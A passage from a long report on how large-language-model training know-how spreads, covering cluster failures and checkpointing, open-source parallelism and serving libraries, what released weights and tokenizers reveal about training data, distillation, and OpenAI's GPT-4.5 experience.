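| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | about 16,000 | 419 in 54 days | about 18 |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 | 103 in 21.9 days | about 28 |

The teams counted different things, so small differences mean little. OPT's cluster looks unusually unreliable. At top speed it could have finished the calculation in about 34 days, but the run took two months. But judging by these figures, Llama 3's GPUs were no more reliable than BLOOM's, and Llama 3 used 40 times as many.

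Recovery from interruptions improved. Meta's engineers restarted OPT's training by hand at least 35 times, pausing the run, testing for bad machines and taking them out of service. Over 54 days of Llama 3 training, software handled all but three of the interruptions. BigScience had also automated most of its recovery, but it still needed someone to watch the run at weekends, and several times a software deadlock or a full disk stopped training for five to ten hours.

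How often to save a checkpoint is a matter of arithmetic. BigScience saved one every three hours, so a crash cost an hour and a half on average, or 1–2% of a week. At Llama 3's failure rate the same schedule would have wasted about 40% of the time, assuming that failures come at random and restarts are instant. A formula that the computer scientist John Young published in 1974 gives a good interval:

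*T* ≈ √(2 × *s* × *M*),

where *s* is the time it takes to save and *M* is the average time between failures. If saving takes one minute and a failure comes every 186 minutes, a team should save about every 19 minutes. This was published knowledge long before anyone trained a language model, but a team needs a cluster and some experience of it to know *M*.

A slow machine is harder to notice than a crashed one because the run continues. In most large runs, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so a single GPU working at 80% of its normal speed can slow thousands of others to about the same pace. CoreWeave's *Why Distributed Training Fails at Scale* lists overheating and memory errors among the faults that can degrade a run without crashing it. CoreWeave rents out GPUs, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, but Meta's and BigScience's experience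 is consistent with its account. The remedy is to time each machine separately and replace the slow ones.

Silent data corruption is a chip returning a wrong number without reporting an error. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 interruptions to it. An engineer may not be able to distinguish it from a bad batch of text or an unstable model using the loss curve alone, but can rerun the same step from a checkpoint on different chips. If the results differ, a chip is probably at fault. This test works only if the software gives identical results every time, which takes deliberate effort. Argonne National Laboratory's course on pretraining (2026) teaches a related check for new software. Whenever Argonne's engineers merge outside changes into their training code, they first run a short test whose loss, gradient size and peak memory must exactly match a stored baseline. The course also covers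 checkpointing and automatic restarts, which Meta's engineers had to work out during the OPT run.

### What the logs leave out

These records come from teams that finished and chose to publish. *ML Engineering* (2024) lists one public logbook for 2021 and three for 2022, although many more groups were training large models by then. Teams that gave up have little reason to write about it, so the logs probably understate how often inexperience causes projects to fail. BigScience is a partial exception, since it published the failure that came before its success.

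Engineers also write down what seems important at the time. Marin's two accounts of the switch to QK-norm differ on how long the loss took to recover, 6.5 billion tokens in one and about 10 billion in the other. Marin warns that it wrote its account of the 8-billion-parameter model after the run and may have got minor details wrong. Some decisions are recorded only as a conclusion. On whether to use z-loss by default, Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* concludes that it "seems not harmful". Readers learn what Marin chose, but would have to open the linked discussion to judge whether the same choice suits another model.

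### Cottier's study of GPT-3's successors

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, compares the developers that followed GPT-3. It covers nine models, including GPT-3. Seven counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning they were similar in design, at least as capable and trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. Cottier included two weaker models because they were interesting for other reasons. He built a database of the models' dates, compute, costs and team sizes, and consulted people who had trained such models. He gave ranges for his estimates, many of which were best guesses.

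DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, while Meta took 23 months to announce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, and had lacked only the insight that scaling up would improve models so predictably. For everyone else, he ranked access to compute as the largest obstacle and machine-learning and engineering expertise as the second.

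Cottier estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries in an average project, with a range of 3 to 81. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, never got enough GPUs to try a full-size model. Cottier's case that expertise mattered rested more on interviews and on which groups had succeeded. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly built a full-size model on its own.

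The ranking probably understates expertise because, as Cottier acknowledged, salaries do not capture how hard it is to hire the few people who have done the work. He estimated that a team with a compute budget of about $2 million would have needed talent and hardware found only in the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, it would have needed only four people with two years of relevant experience between them, because it could afford more failures. Part of an apparent shortage of compute is therefore a shortage of skill. Meta's final run for OPT cost about $1.7 million by his estimate, and the whole project used about $6 million of compute, including trial and error.

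Sid Black of EleutherAI told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that his group had the skill for a full-size run and lacked only the GPUs. Cottier thought this was overconfident, since the group had never faced the problems of such a run. BigScience's trouble when it first used all 48 machines supports Cottier's view.

The study's most useful idea is Cottier's "diffusion cascade". A developer may keep its model closed, but other groups release tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, and each release makes the next group's attempt easier. On a scale of importance from 1 to 5, Cottier gave open-source tools a 5 (Nvidia's Megatron-LM was part of the code behind OPT and BLOOM), accumulated details from papers a 4, and smaller models and datasets a 3 each. The scores are his judgment, but the later history of loss spikes fits the idea. BLOOM's team took its formula for initial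 weights from the Microsoft and Nvidia paper, and Marin took the fix for its spikes from Allen Institute and DeepMind reports.

A cascade also implies that keeping a single model secret does limited good if everything around it is public. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. He thought both delays probably slowed other developers significantly.

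### What has changed since 2022

Small teams can now do what Cottier thought only well-funded companies and their partners had managed. Marin, which belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena, had about ten full-time staff when it launched the 535-billion-parameter model, up from one a year earlier. The run took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eight times GPT-3's compute. The team was experienced, but mostly from training several smaller models in public rather than from working on a frontier model.

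Compute is still an obstacle. Marin depended on a gift of GPU time from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Cottier had ranked such sponsorship second among the factors that speed up diffusion, after publicity about GPT-3's abilities. He also observed that in the West it had only helped smaller groups catch up to where leading laboratories were in 2020.

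The cascade has gone less far in post-training. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, describes work on Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter Marin model, and estimates from Marin's own tests that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer writes that open-source RL software is immature compared with frontier laboratories' software, and that very little high-quality RL data is public. Unlike other new companies, Marin chose not to buy private datasets. It is publishing its code and data, which should save the next open project some work.

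## Open-source training and serving software

Much of what teams such as Meta's and BigScience's learned is now in software that anyone can download and use without understanding it. The work that developers still redo themselves or hire specialists to do shows what the shared libraries lack.

### Why a model does not fit on one chip

Training a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes at least 2.8 TB of memory in the usual setup, eight times the 350 GB needed to store the parameters at two bytes each. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes per parameter. Two hold the parameter and two hold its gradient, which tells the optimizer how to change it. The optimizer uses the other 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages based on past gradients. A large GPU in 2021 held 80 GB, so training needed at least 35 of them, before counting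 the activations.

In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) spread one copy of a large language model over 96 GPUs, with about 29 GB on each. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training library, divides the work in three ways.

Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside a layer. One part of each layer takes a table of numbers *X*, multiplies it by a matrix *A*, applies a simple function *f* to every number and multiplies the result by a second matrix *B*. Megatron-LM gives each of eight GPUs an eighth of *A*'s columns and the matching eighth of *B*'s rows, so that the answer is

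*Z* = *f*(*XA*₁)*B*₁ + … + *f*(*XA*₈)*B*₈.

Each GPU can calculate its own term alone, because *f* treats every number separately, and the GPUs exchange data only to add the terms. Splitting *A* by rows would force them to exchange data before applying *f* as well. Narayanan and colleagues needed only a few lines of code for this, but someone first had to work out which way to split the matrix.

The GPUs still have to combine results several times per layer, so tensor parallelism works best among the eight GPUs of one server, which have fast links. Between servers, Megatron-LM uses pipeline parallelism. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so 12 servers can hold eight layers each and pass their results down the line. Training then works back along the line, from the last server to the first, to calculate the gradients. The last server therefore has nothing to do at the start of a batch, while it waits for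 the first results, or at the end, while the earlier servers finish. As a share of working time, the idle time is

(*p* − 1) / *m*,

where *p* is the number of stages in the line and *m* the number of pieces into which the library cuts the batch. With 12 stages and 12 pieces the idle time is 92% of the working time, and with 96 pieces it is 11%.

Data parallelism then copies the whole arrangement and gives each copy different text. Sixteen copies use 1,536 GPUs, and if the batch has 1,536 passages, each copy gets 96 passages.

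Microsoft's DeepSpeed library includes ZeRO, a method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced. Plain data parallelism keeps a full copy of the parameters, gradients and optimizer states on every GPU, which takes 120 GB each for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. With 64 GPUs, splitting the optimizer states among them cuts this to 31 GB, splitting the gradients too cuts it to 17 GB, and splitting the parameters as well cuts it to under 2 GB. Only the last step adds communication, about 50% more. Users did not have to restructure their models, which tensor and pipeline parallelism often required. Rajbhandari and colleagues expected ZeRO to let ordinary data scientists train models of up to 13 billion parameters, whereas standard data parallelism ran out of memory at 1.4 billion.

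The choice of method can matter more than the number of chips. Narayanan and colleagues estimated how long each method would take to train a GPT-3-sized model on 300 billion tokens with the same batch size.

| GPUs | Megatron-LM's combination | ZeRO's third stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 84 days | 90 days |
| 768 | 43 days | 74 days |
| 1,536 | 23 days | 74 days |

When Nvidia tested ZeRO, a competitor to its own method, the last 768 GPUs brought no gain with ZeRO alone, because each GPU spent more of its time waiting for data from other servers. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that ZeRO might scale better in combination with tensor parallelism.

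PyTorch, the general-purpose toolkit under most of these libraries, has its own versions, including Fully Sharded Data Parallel, which resembles ZeRO's third stage. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes such built-in tools as extensions that need substantial manual setup for the more advanced kinds of splitting.

### Serving and reinforcement learning

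Serving libraries replaced another kind of systems programming, which was managing memory while a model generates text. To generate each new token, a model needs results it calculated for the earlier ones, so the server keeps those results in memory. The length of the answer is unknown in advance. If the server reserves room for 4,000 tokens per conversation and the average conversation uses 500, seven-eighths of the reserved memory sits idle. The vLLM library allocates memory in small blocks as an answer grows, a method called PagedAttention. SGLang, another serving library, also reuses stored results when many requests begin with the same text.

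RL needs training and serving software at the same time, so an RL library has to coordinate the two and keep sending updated parameters to the chips that generate answers. ByteDance released an open-source RL library called verl, and Z.ai released one called slime, which it wrote for its own models. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), slime saves time by generating answers in 8-bit precision while training in 16-bit. Z.ai then used slime for all the post-training of its next major model, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai's developers could add new kinds of tasks without changing the underlying system. Newer libraries, such as the one in *MOLT* (2026), aim to do similar work with less code.

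GLM-5 shows that a public RL library can be good enough for a large open-weight model. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could do the same, since Z.ai employs the people who wrote the library.

### Evidence that the libraries helped

Cottier found that Nvidia's Megatron-LM formed a significant part of the code for four models built elsewhere: Meta's OPT-175B, AI21's Jurassic-1-Jumbo, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. As far as he could tell, all but OPT also used DeepSpeed. He thinks the Nvidia team had to spend time filling the gap that OpenAI left by keeping its own software private. Meta and AI21 chose the shared code even though they had professional engineers, so it benefited more than just volunteers and universities. Google and DeepMind used Google's own tools. Cottier found it hard to say how much Megatron-LM helped, and the teams that used it might have succeeded without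 it. He judged that it significantly lowered the talent needed to start such a project.

*The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2023), an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a Brown University graduate student who had replicated GPT-2. The student said that a high school student could do it with the Megatron code and enough money. The Brown team had announced its copy in *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, partly to show that OpenAI could not rely on the model being hard to reproduce.

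The student was judging the difficulty of something he had already done, and GPT-2 is an easy case. It has 1.5 billion parameters, which by Rajbhandari's count need 24 GB, so it is about the smallest size that requires splitting. Cottier extends the claim to GPT-3 "by the same logic", but his own cases give reason to doubt this. BigScience had Megatron-LM's code, but its large trial model still failed. Sid Black of EleutherAI told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend, though he was glad to have them and called Megatron-LM "really fast".

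### What large developers rewrite

Developers of the largest open-weight models use published methods but replace code that doesn't work with their own designs. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a reader's notes on Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, lists a 16-way pipeline, a 16-way split of the experts and the first stage of ZeRO, all of which are public methods.

DeepSeek trains on its own framework, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains several changes it made for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. With the AdamW optimizer, ZeRO can split a matrix anywhere because AdamW updates each number separately. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4, and Muon's updates use the whole matrix at once. DeepSeek therefore assigned whole matrices to GPUs, using a packing algorithm to balance the load, which increased memory use by less than 10%. V4 also compresses its stored results by different amounts in different layers,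 which violates assumptions behind PagedAttention, so DeepSeek designed a new memory layout for serving.

Moonshot's next model caused similar trouble. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) lists a new mix of layers, some of which keep a running memory that overwrites itself, and says that "most of a serving stack's assumptions break somewhere". SGLang and Miles, an RL library, still supported the model on the day its weights were released, because their maintainers had worked with Moonshot and Nvidia beforehand.

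Mixture-of-experts models create another problem. Their experts sit on different chips, so in every layer the chips have to send tokens to the right experts and collect the results, and they may wait while the data travels. DeepSeek processes the experts in waves, so that chips compute one wave while the data for the next arrives. This made general serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional implementation. DeepSeek also published a rule of thumb for V4-Pro that each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second of computing speed.

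*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMD made pretraining 12.7% faster by rearranging the model's connections so that some parts of a layer start from slightly older results instead of waiting for new ones. In a test on 200 billion tokens, the average score was about the same with the change (50.38) as without it (50.33). AMD otherwise used public software, with Megatron-LM for pretraining, Miles for RL and SGLang for serving, and released its training code.

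### What the code leaves out

A team using Megatron-LM has to choose the number of tensor, pipeline and data divisions itself. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline splitting could halve the speed on the same GPUs. They suggest rules of thumb, such as using tensor parallelism within a server and pipelines between servers, but other settings have no general rule. For example, the best size for the pieces of a batch depends on the model, the length of the pipeline and the batch itself, and choosing it well raised speed by up to 15% in their tests. A configuration file from someone else's cluster may therefore run correctly but waste a lot of money.

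Ma and colleagues studied 849 problems that users had reported with DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, a similar library. Configuration errors, misuse of the library's functions and mismatched software components were among the most frequent causes. Managing versions and dependencies fixed 37% of cases, and adjusting distributed features and communication settings fixed another 32%. Most of this work is tedious rather than deeply tacit, and a checklist could help with it. But the study kept only closed reports that were clear enough to reproduce and did not require changes to the library, which would exclude many of the hardest failures. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models* (Yu and Niu, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in the three libraries themselves.

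Other faults produce no error message to report. DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt an RL job at any moment, and the obvious remedy, restarting unfinished answers, favors short answers because long ones are more likely to be interrupted. If each 1,000 tokens has a 10% chance of interruption, a 1,000-token answer finishes 90% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 35% of the time. Training on the completed answers then pushes the model toward brevity. DeepSeek instead saves each token as the model writes it and resumes from there. The explanation is short, but a team that had not read it could spend weeks looking for the cause in its rewards or data.

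Shared code also tends to work best on the chips its authors use. DeepSeek tested its faster expert calculation on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips but released only the Nvidia version. Running a smaller V4 model on older AMD chips took "correctness recovery" as well as performance tuning, according to the title of *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026). *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) adapts ZeRO-style splitting to the slow links of Frontier, an American supercomputer.

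Companies hire people for this work. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) describes a ByteDance advertisement for a specialist to build the company's own serving engine on Nvidia's programming tools, and another that gave priority to people who had optimized software for Ascend or Cambricon chips. ByteDance gives away verl, so it evidently distinguishes the code it can share from the engine that its running costs depend on. The advertisements cannot show whether the missing knowledge is tacit or simply takes many hours of skilled labor.

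### Who gains most

Open-source software expands what newcomers can attempt more than what established labs can. OpenAI and Google already had software for very large models when Nvidia released its 2021 version of Megatron-LM, but EleutherAI would otherwise have had to write its own. Researchers benefit in the same way. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) tested a new way to assign tokens to experts by replacing one component of Megatron-LM and keeping all its methods of splitting the model.

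The largest developers save the most compute. A 12.7% increase in speed cuts training time by about 11%, which would save about 360,000 GPU-hours on a pretraining run as large as Beam's but only about 1,100 on a university run of 10,000 GPU-hours. Experienced teams are also better able to adapt the code, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts.

Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD have a reason to publish their methods that model developers lack, because they sell more chips when more people can train models. This probably helps explain why techniques for splitting a model across chips became public so much sooner than the data recipes of leading companies.

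Open-weight developers benefit from shared code as well, since outsiders cannot use a model that no library supports. Before releasing K3's weights, Moonshot wrote in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it was working with open-source maintainers and companies that would serve the model. Moonshot got engineering help from this work, which also gave its competitors public code that handles K3's new design. Developers that keep their weights private don't need such help, so there is no comparable public code for their newest designs.

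## What released model weights reveal

When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, other companies could run the model the same day and train it further on their own data. A weight release passes on much less of the knowledge needed to build a comparable model from scratch, though researchers have found ways to extract some of that too.

### What the files contain

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see how many layers it has, how wide they are, how many experts it uses and how large its vocabulary is. The code that runs the model supplies the rest of the architecture. The files do not include the training text, the order in which it was used, the learning rates or the developer's abandoned runs. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, and that calling such releases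 "open source" often overstates their transparency.

The files also leave out the reasons for each choice. A developer who copied the narrowed component in Beam, for example, would adopt a workaround for a bug it might not have.

According to the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a model's weights are a single digital object, while the techniques behind them are scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Some techniques, though, are simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation.

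### Data proportions from a tokenizer

The tokenizer, a small file used to cut text into tokens, reveals a surprising amount about training data. Most developers make one with byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. It records the joins in order in a merge list. The order depends on how common each pair was in the sample, and therefore on what kind of text the developer used.

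Suppose a developer used only English prose and Python code, and an outsider has counted three pairs in samples of each. The figures are invented.

| Pair | Per million characters of English | Per million characters of Python |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Two spaces | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| "i" and "n" | 16,000 | 12,000 |

If *α* is the share of Python, a million characters of the mixture contain 24 − 18*α* thousand occurrences of "th", 1 + 39*α* thousand double spaces and 16 − 4*α* thousand occurrences of "in". If "th" comes before the double space in the merge list, then 24 − 18*α* is at least 1 + 39*α*, so Python made up at most 40% of the text. If the double space comes before "in", Python made up at least 35%. Together, these three entries put the share between 35% and 40%, and a real merge list has tens of thousands of entries.

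Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, applied this reasoning to 116 kinds of text at once. At each step, the pair *m* that the program joined must have been at least as common as any other pair *p*:

Σ *α*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*m*) ≥ Σ *α*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*p*),

where *α*ᵢ is the unknown share of text of kind *i*, and *c*ᵢ is how often a pair occurs in a sample of that kind after the earlier joins. The samples differ from the developer's own text, so some of the inequalities conflict, and a solver looks for the shares that violate them least.

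Hayase and colleagues first tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. With five kinds of mostly English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because the five kinds share most of their vocabulary. The method was also much less accurate when the samples came from a different source than the tokenizer's text. Using Wikipedia samples to analyze tokenizers trained on web pages raised the error for the ten languages to about 1.7 points.

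They then analyzed commercial tokenizers and estimated that the training text was 99% English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63% code for GPT-3.5's, and 39% in languages other than English for GPT-4o's. OpenAI had published these tokenizers to let customers count tokens and estimate their bills, so the method works even on models whose weights are secret. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists downloadable tokenizers from Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek as well.

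A competitor cannot be sure that these proportions match the model's training data. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, but Hayase and colleagues estimated that they made up 23% of the text used to train its tokenizer. They suspect that Meta used a different mixture for each. For Llama 3, Meta took OpenAI's list of 100,000 merges and added 27,744 of its own, so only the additions contain information about Meta's text.

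Companies can also withhold the merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without one and that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit. The vocabulary may still reveal something about the training text if its tokens are numbered in the order they were merged. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used that numbering to estimate how often individual tokens occurred. On the SmolLM tokenizer, whose training text is public, their estimates were off by about 6% on average. Some of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models, but they did not check the method against Qwen's training text, which Alibaba has not released.

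### Estimating what a model was trained on

Outsiders can also study the text that a model writes. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models neutral prompts, used a classifier to sort the output by type, and corrected for the classifier's known mistakes. For example, if the classifier recognizes only 80% of scientific papers, never mistakes anything else for one, and labels 8% of the output as scientific papers, the true share is 10%.

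They tested the method on models with published recipes and measured how much the estimated mixture overlapped with the real one. With six broad categories, the overlap was about 95% for three of the first four models and 79% for the other. It was 62–66% with 17 categories and 30% with 87 programming languages. The high scores are less impressive because most of these models were trained mainly on web text. A guess of 100% web would have scored 81% for the first OLMo model, where the method scored 94%, and 95.5% for OLMo 2, where the method scored 89%.

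The method also could not distinguish Common Crawl from C4, a filtered version of it. When Luo and colleagues treated the two as separate categories, the overlap for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 95% to 42%. The distinction matters to a competitor because developers start from much the same web pages but filter them differently.

More is recoverable about fine-tuning, which uses far less text. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, point out that a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB, while the text used to fine-tune it may take up less than 1 GB. Their method needs the weights from both before and after fine-tuning. Training on a document nudges the weights in some direction, so they calculated the nudge *u*(*x*) that each public document *x* would give, and looked for a set that maximizes

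Σ *u*(*x*) · (*W*_after − *W*_before).

Training on such a set of documents would move the model toward its final weights. Choosing the documents with the best individual scores worked badly because they tended to be similar, so the team added documents one at a time, taking into account those it had already chosen.

In one test, they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to sort news stories into four topics. They then trained a fresh copy on 1,000 Wikipedia passages that the method had selected and the fine-tuned model had labeled. The copy was right 80% of the time, compared with 66% when trained on randomly selected passages and 88% when trained on the real data. The gap between selected and real data was wider on two other tasks, with accuracies of 60% and 88% for sorting encyclopedia entries and 64% and 81% for judging film reviews. The method therefore finds usable substitutes for the training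 data but does not recover the original text.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a related idea to estimate the proportions in which the fine-tuning data were mixed. The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT, an older language model, and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. The team has not tried the method on a large modern model. Neither team applied its method to pretraining, which starts from random weights.

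A simpler attack on post-training data has worked better. During post-training, chat models learn a format that puts special markers around each user's message. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a question and an answer. They repeated this a million times with OLMo 2, whose post-training data is public, and found many outputs nearly identical to examples in that data.

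They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples, after filtering them with another model. It scored 78% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 74% for a model trained on the original data, but did worse on competition mathematics (17% against 21%) and following instructions (50% against 66%). The same approach recovered most of the gain from an RL dataset. A company that releases a post-trained model may therefore also be releasing a rough copy of its prompts. The copy does not show how the company chose them, and someone who wants to use them for RL still has to build the training system.

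AI models have begun to read weights directly. Takehi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play, and raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) examines that report using a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and had no tools. Claude used running averages, which move by a fixed fraction at each training step, to work out correctly that one network had trained for only about three steps. But it also said that networks trained on pictures of fast food had learned from CIFAR-10, a famous collection of animal and vehicle photographs. It still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, after Ahmed had scrambled a network's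 weights. Most of his results come from single runs, and he did not test editing, so they do not refute the earlier report, but they suggest that a correct guess about training data may come from familiarity with popular datasets and not from the weights.

### Copying behavior by distillation

Competitors can also train their own models on a released model's answers. DeepSeek used R1 this way when it fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that these examples contain about 4 billion tokens, roughly one six-thousandth of the text in Beam's main run, and compares the results. AIME and MATH are the mathematics tests described earlier, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

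| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so someone who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation had copied nearly everything.

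Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the savings varied so much by test, it looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to its much cheaper "mini" version only 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold in compute across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. The comparison may overstate Olmo 3's advantage, since Olmo 3 trailed a smaller Qwen3 model in Qin's tests.

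Distillation works because the student has a target for every token. A student trained to predict R1's solutions learns to check its work and backtrack, which DeepSeek had to produce by RL. The student's developer can skip the RL but does not learn how to do it. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME, far above the 22.3% that a Qwen model of that size reached through RL. But when the teacher cannot solve a type of problem, the student has no good solutions to copy, and its developer needs the RL method.

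Nathan Lambert argues that a model usually needs large-scale RL, in which it learns from its own attempts, to reason in many different environments, so a company that distills will probably still have to build the environments and run the training itself. Epoch AI repeats this argument.

Developers can distill closed models as well. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Open weights make distillation easier, because the owner cannot cut off access and the copier can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, not just the token it outputs.

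### Building on other developers' weights

Companies have built products on models they could not or chose not to pretrain themselves. Perplexity, an AI search company, built a version of its Sonar model on Meta's Llama 3.3. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

Adapting a released model can teach a team a lot about post-training. The DAPO team, for example, could afford its RL experiments because Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the Qwen model it used. But this work gives engineers no practice at filtering billions of web pages, judging which small-scale results will hold at full size or rescuing a run whose loss has shot up. If Arrow was right that people learn by solving new problems, these engineers will get better at post-training but remain beginners at pretraining.

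Arcee moved from adapting other developers' models to pretraining its own. It was known for MergeKit, a toolkit for combining models, and for customized versions of Llama and Qwen. In 2025 it pretrained a 4.5-billion-parameter model, and it later trained the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large. Its path fits both views of open weights. The earlier work gave it customers as well as engineers who knew how models behave, but it learned to pretrain by pretraining smaller models first, and it relied on another company, DatologyAI, to curate the text.

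The best argument that open weights narrow the gap in know-how is that they make practice cheaper. A newcomer can do serious RL research without a pretraining budget, generate synthetic text with a strong model, and compare its own attempts with a working example. But established companies can use the same releases, and Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations helps companies with little compute much more than it helps those with a lot. It finds that open models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant interval. If outsiders could learn the whole method from weights, that interval should have shrunk, although the difference in compute could have kept it from shrinking.

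Know-how has also spread without released weights. OpenAI never released the weights of o1, its first reasoning model, but several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. Knowing that the method worked seems to have greatly helped teams that already had the skills to reconstruct it.

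Teams without pretraining skills depend on the next release. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, while Meta has wavered over whether to keep releasing its own. If releases stopped, a company that has only adapted other developers' models could keep using the last one it downloaded, but its engineers would have to pretrain a replacement without ever having done so.

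## Learning inside firms and the movement of staff

A company that has built several generations of models has tools, records and employees that a newcomer lacks. The newcomer can hire some of those employees, but it may still lack what a team learns by working together on the same code and the same failures.

### What OpenAI learned by building GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after about two years of work. Soon afterward, in a video conversation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked three people who had worked on the pretraining how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. One guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the conversation. The guess was about OpenAI's own staff using OpenAI's software, so it suggests that the company had turned much of what it learned from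 GPT-4 into code and records. A rival without that code would probably need more people.

Passages that Lockwood transcribes in *GPT 4.5* show what else the company had accumulated. Its engineers had built monitoring systems to help them tell whether a failure came from a broken machine, corrupted data or a bug in their code, and had done several very large trial runs before the real one. According to Deciphr AI, planning began a year before training, and the people designing the model worked closely with those running the hardware for six to nine months before launch.

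The team also knew how often to expect false alarms. One member said that when the run looked really bad, it turned out fine about half the time, and that a lower figure would mean they weren't looking closely enough. Engineers new to the work would not know what proportion to expect, and might stop the run too often or not often enough.

Experience did not always lead the team to the right answer. The software crashed about once in every hundred or thousand steps, which was rare enough to ignore, but the engineers insisted on finding the cause. When they voted on the possible causes, the true one got the fewest votes. It was a fault in a PyTorch summing routine, on a code path few users reach. Fixing it also cured several problems that had seemed unrelated.

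Some of what OpenAI had learned from GPT-4 did not carry over to GPT-4.5. The new model needed more chips than one cluster held, so OpenAI had to train it across several and could not reuse the GPT-4 software unchanged. Some of the improvements also scaled differently than the researchers had expected.

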